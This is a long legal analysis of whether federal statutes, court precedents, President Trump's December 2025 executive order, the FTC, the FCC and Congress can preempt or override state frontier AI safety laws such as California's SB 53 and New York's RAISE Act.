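Express and field preemption are the easiest to rule out. Congress has not expressly barred states from regulating frontier developers' safety practices, and it cannot have occupied a field it has not regulated. That leaves conflict preemption. Gregory Dickinson's *Calibrating Chevron for Preemption* (2011) divides it into impossibility preemption, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, and obstacle preemption, when it can but the state law frustrates Congress's aims. Obstacle preemption is vaguer, which makes it attractive to challengers and leads some justices to distrust it.

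Courts usually start with a presumption against preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine had lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It presumed that Congress does not displace the states' police power unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose," and found no such purpose. When Congress expanded the FDA's powers in 1962, it added a savings clause that preserved state law except where it directly conflicted with the federal law. The manufacturer could also have complied with both state and federal law, because it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's approval.

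*Wyeth* considerably strengthens the states' position. Vermont could require a stronger warning on a drug label that federal officials had reviewed for decades, whereas no federal official has to approve a developer's safety framework.

In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court did not apply the presumption to Washington State's rules for oil tankers, because the federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest days. Judge Sannes used similar reasoning when she denied New York the presumption in the climate case. Congress has never regulated the safety of general-purpose software the way it has regulated ships, though a challenger could argue that computing and national security have also long been federal concerns.

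Even without the presumption, a challenger must point to a legal text. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), three immigrants without permission to work had put other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took restaurant jobs. Kansas prosecuted them under its ordinary identity theft and false information laws. They argued that federal immigration law left such cases to federal prosecutors, who might prefer to win the cooperation of unauthorized workers and pursue bigger offenders.

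The Court ruled for Kansas by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that preemption must come from the Constitution, a valid statute or a treaty, and that upsetting federal enforcement priorities "is not enough." The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the preferences of federal officers. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would have gone further and abandoned obstacle preemption.

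*Garcia* makes it hard for a developer to argue that SB 53 conflicts with a general federal policy of light regulation. In *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order and Its Impact on IP Rights*, the law firm MBHB points out that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot itself preempt them, because it is not federal law under the Supremacy Clause.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. That makes it the closest thing to an express preemption clause that a frontier developer could cite.

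Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers, since the company that trained the model helps to create them. The frontier laws mostly avoid this question because they penalize a developer for failing to publish its own documents, follow its framework or report its incidents. None of these duties treats the developer as the publisher of a user's words.

A challenger could reply that a developer promises in its framework to stop users from misusing the model, so penalizing it for breaking that promise amounts to penalizing it for what users did. The Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), where a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her and Yahoo had allegedly promised to remove them but didn't. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving them up, but not her claim that it broke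 its promise. A framework differs because the state forces the company to make the promise, though the company still chooses what to promise.

In 2023, a federal trial judge in California also rejected a Section 230 challenge to a law that made social media companies publish their content policies and report on how they enforced them. The judge reasoned that the law imposed liability only for failing to make the disclosures. An appeals court later blocked part of the law, but on First Amendment grounds.

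### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export sensitive goods and technology. In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, almost exactly the threshold the states later used. In May, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

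That rule would not have displaced the state laws even if it had survived. It determined which foreigners could receive a model's weights, while the state laws determine what a developer tells the public and state officials about its safety practices. The 2018 act expressly preempts only state laws about foreign boycotts, so a court would probably infer that Congress did not mean to displace state laws on other subjects.

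An actual conflict could arise if a state required a company to publish technical details that federal law barred it from sharing with foreigners. The three statutes guard against this by allowing redactions for national security. The Illinois audit poses a slightly harder problem, because the auditor must see unredacted documents, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside the United States. But the developer can choose an auditor whose staff may lawfully see the material.

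### Defense work and federal contracts

Federal contracts give developers a better argument, though only for part of their business. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas convicted a contractor for working on an Air Force base without a state license. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because federal law already required officials to choose a responsible contractor, and the license requirement would have let Arkansas review their choice.

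If the Pentagon hired a developer to run a classified model at a base in New York, the developer could cite *Leslie Miller* and argue that New York's filing and fee requirements put conditions on the Pentagon's choice of contractor. New York would answer that Arkansas examined a contractor's qualifications, while New York only collects ownership and contact details. That is a good answer, but a judge might still exempt the military model.

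Classified information is an easier case because federal law makes it a crime to give classified test results to someone without clearance. A developer could not lawfully show them to an Illinois auditor without clearance, so impossibility preemption would clearly excuse it from sharing those results, but not from the rest of the audit.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 protects companies from liability for acts that result from obeying federal orders under it. A developer could invoke that protection if the government ordered it to do something that broke a state rule, but not merely because its models are useful to the military. *Hencely*, the combat-zone injury case, shows that even a contractor working for the armed forces does not escape state law just because its work is important.

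### Voluntary federal testing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. Challengers to a state law could argue that the federal government deliberately chose cooperation and that state penalties undermine that choice.

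Their best precedent is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A federal regulation let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, including airbags, because regulators wanted a mix of restraints introduced gradually. The Court held that a driver could not sue Honda under local law for choosing something other than an airbag, because such a suit would in effect take away a choice that the regulation was meant to preserve.

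But *Geier* depended on a regulation with the force of law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for motorboats and decided not to require them. The Court unanimously let a man whose wife had died in a propeller accident sue the manufacturer, because a decision not to regulate does not by itself forbid states to act. Voluntary testing of AI models is much closer to *Sprietsma* than to *Geier*. A developer can cooperate with federal testers and still send California its incident reports. A developer that says state penalties would make companies less willing to cooperate is making roughly the argument that failed in *Garcia*.

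### Why nuclear power is different

AI executives and their critics often compare frontier AI to nuclear technology. States may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but the Supreme Court's nuclear cases show that this limit comes from a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, and not from the danger of radiation or its importance to national defense. The comparison therefore helps challengers to state AI laws less than it seems to.

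The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses. Congress gave the licensing agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, exclusive power over the safety of reactors and nuclear materials. It left the states their traditional control over electricity, including decisions about whether a new plant is needed and what rates it may charge. In 1959, Congress let the agency hand some safety powers to states by agreement, and added that this did not affect the states' power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards."

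In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid. But California said its reason was economic. Without a way to dispose of waste, storage pools could fill up, reactors might have to close, and customers could face unpredictable costs.

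The Court accepted that explanation even though the ban had developed from a rejected ballot measure that openly referred to danger to Californians. White thought it pointless to search for the legislature's true motive, because the state could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing to certify that they were needed.

States could not defend their frontier AI laws in the same way. The laws' stated purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and New York could not credibly claim that it requires incident reports for economic reasons. If Congress gave a federal agency exclusive authority over the safety of frontier models, as it did for reactors, courts would probably find these laws preempted even if the statute never mentioned the states.

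A year after *Pacific Gas*, the Court showed that even a federally occupied field can leave room for state law. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in November 1974 and died in an unrelated car crash a week later. Her father sued the plant's operator, Kerr-McGee, and the jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

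In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that state law could impose punitive damages on a nuclear plant operator, even though Congress had given a federal agency exclusive control of safety regulation. Kerr-McGee had argued that punishing a plant for unsafe conduct amounts to regulating its safety, and an appeals court had agreed about the punitive damages. The Supreme Court reversed because Congress had assumed that people injured by radiation could still sue under state law. The result is hard to defend on logic alone, because a $10 million penalty changes a company's behavior at least as much as many regulations do. It makes sense only if preemption depends on what Congress decided, and the majority thought Congress had decided to accept that tension. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Court also let a nuclear whistleblower sue under state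 law.

The clearest evidence comes from *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill, Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining in the 1980s. The company argued that Virginia's real aim was to protect people from radiation, a role that *Pacific Gas* had reserved to the federal government. Six justices ruled for Virginia. The Atomic Energy Act gives the federal agency power over uranium only after it leaves the ground, and nobody disputed that mining on private land fell outside the agency's control. Virginia could therefore ban the mine, but it could not set its own radiation rules for the mill next door without federal agreement, even though the ore is equally radioactive before and after it is mined.

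The six justices gave different reasons. Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said that courts should generally ask what a state did, not why, and that no litigant should win by invoking "some brooding federal interest" instead of a legal text. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought his warnings about searching for motives went too far. She found it enough that Congress had left private mining unregulated. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* notes that the case did not settle when a state's purpose matters.

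Chief Justice Roberts dissented because he thought Virginia was using its power over mining to control the safety of milling and waste storage, a field that federal law occupied. His view would not help a frontier developer either, because it applies only when a state indirectly regulates a field that Congress has taken over, and Congress has not taken over AI safety.

The dissent also suggested that national security might require more domestic uranium. Ginsburg replied that if the federal government agreed, it could buy or seize the land and mine it despite Virginia's ban. Similarly, an administration that considers state AI laws dangerous to national security can ask Congress to displace them.

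### The argument from foreign affairs

In a few cases, the Supreme Court has displaced state laws that interfered with foreign policy, sometimes when no federal statute addressed the subject. These cases give challengers their best national security argument. Challengers could argue that frontier models affect military power and the rivalry with China, and that the president may need to bargain with other governments over how companies test or restrain the models. They could add that state disclosure laws could reveal what American models can do and how companies protect them, and could weaken the president's position by imposing duties that he might want to offer other governments in exchange for concessions.

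The Supreme Court went furthest in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), when it struck down an Oregon inheritance rule as an intrusion into foreign affairs. The rule barred people in East Germany from inheriting property in Oregon unless their government gave Americans similar rights and let the heirs keep what they inherited. State judges had used such rules to pass judgment on communist governments. Oregon's rule conflicted with no treaty or statute, and the Justice Department had said that it did not unduly interfere with diplomacy.

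The frontier laws have no comparable feature. They do not mention any foreign country or treat companies differently based on their dealings with one. An incident report might reveal that Chinese hackers had stolen a model's weights, but the state would not have to decide whether China was to blame. Any effect on diplomacy would be incidental, which *Zschernig* allows.

A state cannot avoid *Zschernig* just by labeling its law as ordinary regulation. California extended the deadline for insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the full Ninth Circuit struck down that law because its real purpose was to take a political position on the genocide rather than to regulate insurance. SB 53 would pass this test more easily, since protecting residents from mass casualties is a normal purpose of state law.

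A preemption argument based on *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) requires a federal statute. Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or suspend them as conditions changed. The Court found that the Massachusetts law reduced the president's bargaining power, because he could not offer Burma relief from it. The closest federal statute for AI is the export control act, but SB 53 does not penalize trade with any country or stop the president from restricting or allowing exports.

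The precedent that most threatens the states' laws is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), because it concerned a disclosure law. California required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. Meanwhile, President Clinton agreed with Germany that a new foundation, funded with 10 billion marks by the German government and companies, should handle such claims.

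The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with the president's policy of encouraging voluntary settlements. Justice David Souter wrote that the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." A developer could make the same argument against states that penalize companies for withholding safety information while the federal government tests models by agreement.

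But *Garamendi* differed in two ways that mattered to the decision. The president had made a formal agreement with a foreign government on the same subject, and no such agreement is known to cover the safety disclosures of American AI developers. The information also concerned old insurance policies sold in Europe, whereas a frontier framework describes what a company is doing now to prevent harm that could occur in California. The four dissenters, including Justices Scalia and Thomas, would have upheld even the insurance law because none of the president's agreements mentioned disclosure.

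The Court has since read *Garamendi* narrowly. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned President George W. Bush's instruction that state courts reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling. The Court held that the instruction did not bind Texas. It described *Garamendi* and similar cases as concerning a narrow set of agreements that settled private claims against foreign governments or foreign citizens.

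A disclosure duty on an American developer therefore does not meet the test in any of the three cases. An agreement with another government could change that for particular duties. For example, if the president and China agreed to exchange reports of dangerous AI incidents through a single confidential channel, a developer could argue that separate reports to California and New York undermined the agreement. The developer would still have to persuade a court to extend *Garamendi* beyond the settlement of claims. The argument also would not apply to a filing fee or a published framework.

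## Can the president or a federal agency override state AI laws?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, list the ones the administration considers too burdensome, argue that federal law overrides some of them, and withhold money from states that keep them. In the year since, no state AI law is known to have become unenforceable because of the order.

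### Why an order cannot void a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and does not by itself count as federal law under the Supremacy Clause. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not order his government to take over steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him the authority.

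An executive order that rests on a statute can displace state law. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), a Virginia jury had awarded libel damages to mail carriers whom a union newsletter called "scabs" for refusing to join. The Supreme Court threw out the award because state libel law conflicted with an executive order on federal labor relations. Congress had given the president power over the federal workforce, but it has given him no similar power over AI developers. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that Trump's order does not even claim to preempt state laws.

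Bullock also compared the order with the draft leaked in November 2025, which criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative. The final order criticizes only Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Bullock still expected the administration to target SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but he lowered his estimate from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

| Agency | What the order directs | Known result by early December 2026 |
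|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over unlawful state AI laws | Task force created in January; department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April; no suit against the three frontier laws |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026 | Accounts conflict; no official copy |
| Commerce and other agencies | Withhold some grants from states with disfavored laws | No state has lost money over an AI law |
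| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | Proposed statement in July; no final version |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | No proceeding on a standard |

The order also asked for a legislative proposal, which the White House released in March 2026.

Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list, which determines which states lose broadband money and starts a 90-day deadline for the FCC when published. The order requires the list to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. An official who accepted the compelled speech argument could put all three frontier laws in the second group. Some secondary accounts say that the list appeared in March 2026,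 but the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, said in June that it had not. Publishing the list would not directly change a developer's duties in California.

### Can the United States sue over interstate commerce?

The order suggests two grounds for the task force's lawsuits, the dormant commerce clause and preemption by existing federal regulations, and allows any other ground the attorney general identifies. Bullock doubts that the task force will find many viable claims. He argues that if existing federal rules plausibly preempted a costly state AI law, the companies paying to comply could already have sued.

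His point is weaker for the frontier laws, because some of the companies that might otherwise sue support those laws. A federal lawsuit would not depend on a developer being willing to sue. States also cannot use sovereign immunity, their usual protection from being sued without consent, to block a suit by the United States.

Private companies can bring dormant commerce clause claims, but it is unsettled whether the federal government can. In *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991), the Supreme Court let a trucker sue Nebraska officials over discriminatory taxes under a civil rights statute. That statute protects people and companies, so the federal government would need another basis for its suit.

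The federal government's best authority for suing to block state AI laws without express permission from Congress is *In re Debs* (1895). During the Pullman railroad strike of 1894, the government obtained an injunction against union leaders whose members were stopping trains. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that the government could ask a court to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. No statute expressly authorized the suit, but Congress had already legislated on railroads and the mail, and the strikers were physically blocking trains. A state law that requires AI developers to publish a safety framework is a much less obvious obstruction to interstate commerce.

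The Justice Department has challenged state laws under the dormant commerce clause before. In 2010, it made this claim against part of an Arizona immigration law. The trial judge found that the claim would probably fail on its merits, but did not hold that the government had no right to make it. The department made commerce clause claims again in its 2025 suits over New York's and Vermont's climate superfund acts.

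In 2021, the Justice Department sued Texas over an abortion law that only private citizens could enforce, and a trial judge relied on *Debs* to let the case proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the United States could bring that suit and heard argument, but dismissed the case without deciding the question.

A state would object that the dormant commerce clause protects Congress's authority over commerce, and that Congress may approve a state law that would otherwise violate the clause. If Congress has chosen not to act, the president arguably has no interest of his own for a court to protect. Judge Scarsi's ruling on standing in the California egg case also helps the states. If a state law that may conflict with a federal statute does not injure the United States, a law that burdens only private trade seems even less likely to injure it.

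To establish standing, the government could argue that a state law raises the price of the AI services it buys. It would need evidence that prices actually rose, which would be hard to find if compliance costs are as small a share of developers' revenue as they appear to be. Even with standing, the department would still have to win under *Ross* and *Pike* balancing, just as a company would. It could instead make the foreign affairs argument, but no known agreement with another country supports it.

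### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The order asked the agency to explain how Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 7, almost four months after the order's deadline. The commission voted two to zero to publish it, according to the FTC's press release (2026), and took public comments until July 31.

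Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve users' goals, and consumers reasonably rely on this. A company may therefore be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers its model toward some other goal, for instance by training it to slant factual answers to correct what the company considers historical injustices. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations," do not count as deception unless the company misrepresents how common they are.

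A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC adds that complying with a state law does not excuse deception, and that Section 5 impliedly preempts a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is Colorado's revised act. The agency believes that a developer has a reason to distort its model's answers if it may be liable for a customer's discriminatory use of the model.

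Even if all of this is right, it would hardly affect the frontier laws. Incident reports go to a state office and don't change what users see. A safety framework gives the public more information about a model. The frontier laws also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so on that subject they require much the same thing as Section 5.

The FTC would have to focus on the safeguards a developer promises in its framework. Suppose a developer promises that its model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. An open refusal deceives nobody, even though it withholds a true answer the user wanted, and the developer chose that safeguard itself. The FTC would have a better case if the model instead gave false instructions without telling the user. But no frontier law requires that, so the developer could obey both state and federal law by having the model refuse openly.

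Arnold & Porter suggests a broader argument based on obstacle preemption. The FTC could argue that federal law preempts a state law that pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, even if the state law doesn't require deception. This argument might work against a law that imposes liability for discriminatory results. It would be much harder to use against SB 53, which requires a developer to publish its approach to reducing catastrophic risk.

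Critics also say the FTC has no power to preempt state law in this way. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that only Congress can make the law the administration wants, and that the FTC is trying to frighten companies out of obeying valid state laws. It adds that complying with state law cannot be deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law.

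The first argument is stronger than the second, because consumers may expect a company to obey the law without knowing that a particular law has changed the answers they receive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future avoid this problem in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They accept that obeying a state law is no defense to a violation of federal law, but say the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. They argue that transparency rules require companies to give people more accurate information and that audits can uncover hidden errors.

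EFF and its allies also cite *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). The FCC had published a policy statement on open internet access in 2005 and later issued an order to enforce its principles against Comcast, which was interfering with customers' file sharing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order, writing that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority." The FTC's statement has the same weakness. The FTC can use it to tell companies how it intends to enforce Section 5, but a court would decide for itself what Section 5 means.

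The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which generally favors lighter regulation, also objected, telling the FTC that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. In a separate comment, the State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the agency that the law may hold AI companies to their public statements, but rejected the agency's legal conclusions.

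The FTC can go further than a policy statement by adopting a formal trade rule that defines a particular practice as deceptive, and such a rule can preempt conflicting state law. In the 1980s, the FTC banned certain harsh debt collection tactics that some states allowed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban because it displaced state laws only where they directly conflicted with it, according to *Can the FTC Preempt State AI Laws?*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Trump's order did not call for a rule, and a rule against deceptive outputs would not conflict with a duty to report incidents.

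EFF and its allies argue that even a formal rule would fail if it set a national standard for accuracy in AI. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deception in general and does not mention AI or preemption.

### Section 253 and the net neutrality cases

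The FCC, which regulates telephone service, broadcasting and some other communications, had begun considering state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In a September 2025 inquiry into barriers to building communications networks, it asked whether state limits on AI might effectively stop companies from providing telephone service over wires.

The inquiry relies on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local laws that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing a telecommunications service. The act defines telecommunications as carrying information that a user chooses, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. Unlike a phone call, a chatbot does not fit this definition, because it produces new text in response to what the user typed.

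The FCC could plausibly use Section 253 more narrowly. Phone companies use AI to route calls, detect fraud and manage their networks. If a state banned those uses, the FCC could argue that the ban made it impossible to run a modern phone network. But the frontier laws do not address how phone companies use AI, and requiring a developer such as Anthropic to publish a safety framework does not prevent a phone company from providing service.

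In *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and 22 states, including Arizona and California, objected to the FCC's inquiry. They said that AI is a kind of software, and that the FCC has never tried to regulate software. They argued that if Section 253 covered every use of AI, the agency could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose electronic filing cited cases invented by a chatbot. They also cited a Ninth Circuit decision that Section 253 preempts a state law only if the law actually or effectively prohibits telecommunications service, not if it merely might.

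The FCC's own earlier decisions add to its difficulties. In an order that took effect in 2018, it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It also reclassified broadband as an "information service," over which it has little authority, and tried to bar states from adopting their own net neutrality rules.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but threw out its blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had given up its authority over broadband, and the court wrote that where the agency lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law." Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* applies the same reasoning to AI, which the FCC has never had authority to regulate.

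California passed a net neutrality law in 2018. The Justice Department sued the same day the governor signed it, then dropped the case in 2021 after a change of administration. Industry groups continued their own suit, arguing that the state law conflicted with the federal decision to deregulate. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law, because an agency that had given up its power to regulate a service could not preempt state rules for it.

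New York went further and regulated prices. Its 2021 law required internet providers to offer broadband to low-income households for as little as $15 a month. A trial judge blocked the law, but the Second Circuit reversed 2–1 in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024). It held that Congress had not occupied the field of interstate broadband prices and that the FCC's reclassification had left the agency without power to preempt the law. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in December 2024.

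*Bonta* and *James* are especially useful to the states because they bind federal trial judges in California and New York. In both cases, the FCC had once regulated the service and then formally decided to stop. The agency has made no such decision about frontier models, so a developer that invoked a federal policy of not regulating AI would have a weaker case than the internet providers did.

The FCC also cannot easily reclaim the authority it gave up. It tried to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service again in 2024, but in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is an information service under the statute itself. According to Public Knowledge, AI is even further outside the FCC's authority, because it travels over broadband, which is not such a service.

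Challengers do have one helpful precedent. In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota could not regulate an internet phone service because it was an information service, and any state regulation of information services conflicts with a federal policy of nonregulation. Taken literally, that reasoning could invalidate many state AI laws without any action by the FCC. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, but Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of nonregulation counts as "law" under the Supremacy Clause. *Garcia*, decided the next year, supports those doubts because it required preemption to come from a legal text.

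The disclosure standard in Trump's order would threaten the frontier laws more directly, because it would cover the same subject. The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would open a proceeding on such a standard (Roy 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But the FCC would need a statute that let it make AI developers report anything, and Bullock knows of none. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called the attempt to stretch the Communications Act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

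### Withholding federal money

A state that wins every preemption case could still lose grants. Bullock thinks this part of the order has the most potential to affect state legislation, because the threat can work without a court ruling. The order targets two kinds of money:

- **Broadband grants.** In 2021, Congress created a $42.45 billion program to extend high-speed internet service. More than $21 billion may remain after states have paid for building networks, and the order makes states on the Commerce Department's list ineligible for it, as far as federal law allows.
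- **Other discretionary grants.** Federal agencies are to consider whether they can require states not to enact conflicting AI laws, or to agree not to enforce existing ones while they receive the money.

The leading case on such conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that federal spending must serve the general welfare, and that its conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and not lead states to violate the Constitution. It added that financial pressure could become so great that it amounted to compulsion.

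The clarity requirement comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). The Court compared federal grants to contracts and reasoned that a state must know a grant's conditions to accept them. This requirement helps states that want their broadband money, because the 2021 statute does not require them to give up their AI laws, and the Commerce Department divided the money among the states in June 2023, two and a half years before the order.

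The condition also has little to do with broadband. In *Dole*, the condition served Congress's goal of safer roads, because young people were driving across state lines to drink. According to the order, a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that use them. Bullock finds this implausible, because transparency rules for AI companies would hardly affect anyone's ability to lay cable.

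The strength of the coercion argument varies more by state. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had threatened to end all of a state's Medicaid funding if the state refused to expand the program. Chief Justice Roberts called this "a gun to the head." The average state stood to lose more than 10 percent of its budget, whereas South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent in *Dole*.

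The illustration below assumes a state loses half of its broadband allocation, which is roughly the share at stake nationally. The budget figures are approximate. West Virginia's excludes federal funds, so its loss looks larger than it would under the Court's measure.

| State | Broadband allocation | Half of it | Annual budget | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1.86 billion | $0.93 billion | $320 billion | 0.3% |
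| New York | $0.66 billion | $0.33 billion | $250 billion | 0.1% |
| West Virginia | $1.21 billion | $0.61 billion | $5.3 billion in general revenue | 11% |

California and New York would struggle to show that the broadband funding condition is coercive, especially since each would lose the money only once. Small rural states would have a better coercion argument, but none of them has a frontier AI law. The three states that have one would have a stronger case if they argued that the condition is new, unrelated to broadband and not authorized by Congress.

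*Dole* and *Sebelius* concerned conditions that Congress imposed, and an agency has less freedom to impose its own. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit held that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized it. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island rejected a similar condition that the Transportation Department attached to its grants. According to Bullock, the judge found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

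States would find it harder to sue over the broadband money. Congress exempted decisions in that program from the main statute on agency procedure, which normally lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. In suits under the program's own statute, judges may overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that these limits do not protect an agency that acts wholly outside its authority, but Bullock calls that exception narrow. States would have an easier case over other grants, which lack these protections, unless Congress gave the agency broad discretion over who receives the money.

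A state may also give in before any of this reaches a court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called it unfixable, and he withdrew it earlier in 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. One bill is weak evidence, but it fits Bullock's prediction that the order would discourage Republican states more than Democratic ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

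## How could Congress override state frontier AI laws, and what limits Congress?

Unlike the president, Congress can override state frontier AI laws by passing a statute. Its power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI models in every state. The harder questions are how far a particular bill would reach, and whether Congress may forbid states to regulate AI without setting any rules of its own.

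Congress can also authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant commerce clause. South Carolina taxed out-of-state insurers 3 percent of the premiums from their business in the state but exempted local insurers. In *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the tax because Congress had passed a law the year before declaring that states should continue to regulate and tax insurance. A similar law for frontier AI would end the arguments about Pike balancing. It could not validate a state law that violated the First Amendment, because Congress cannot waive that limit for the states.

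### Attempts since 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

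House Republican leaders tried preemption again that autumn through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up, and the final act dealt with AI in the military and intelligence agencies, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that President Trump's order had called for. The White House asked Congress to keep states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection.

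The next proposal paired preemption with federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have faced federal duties much like those in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification.

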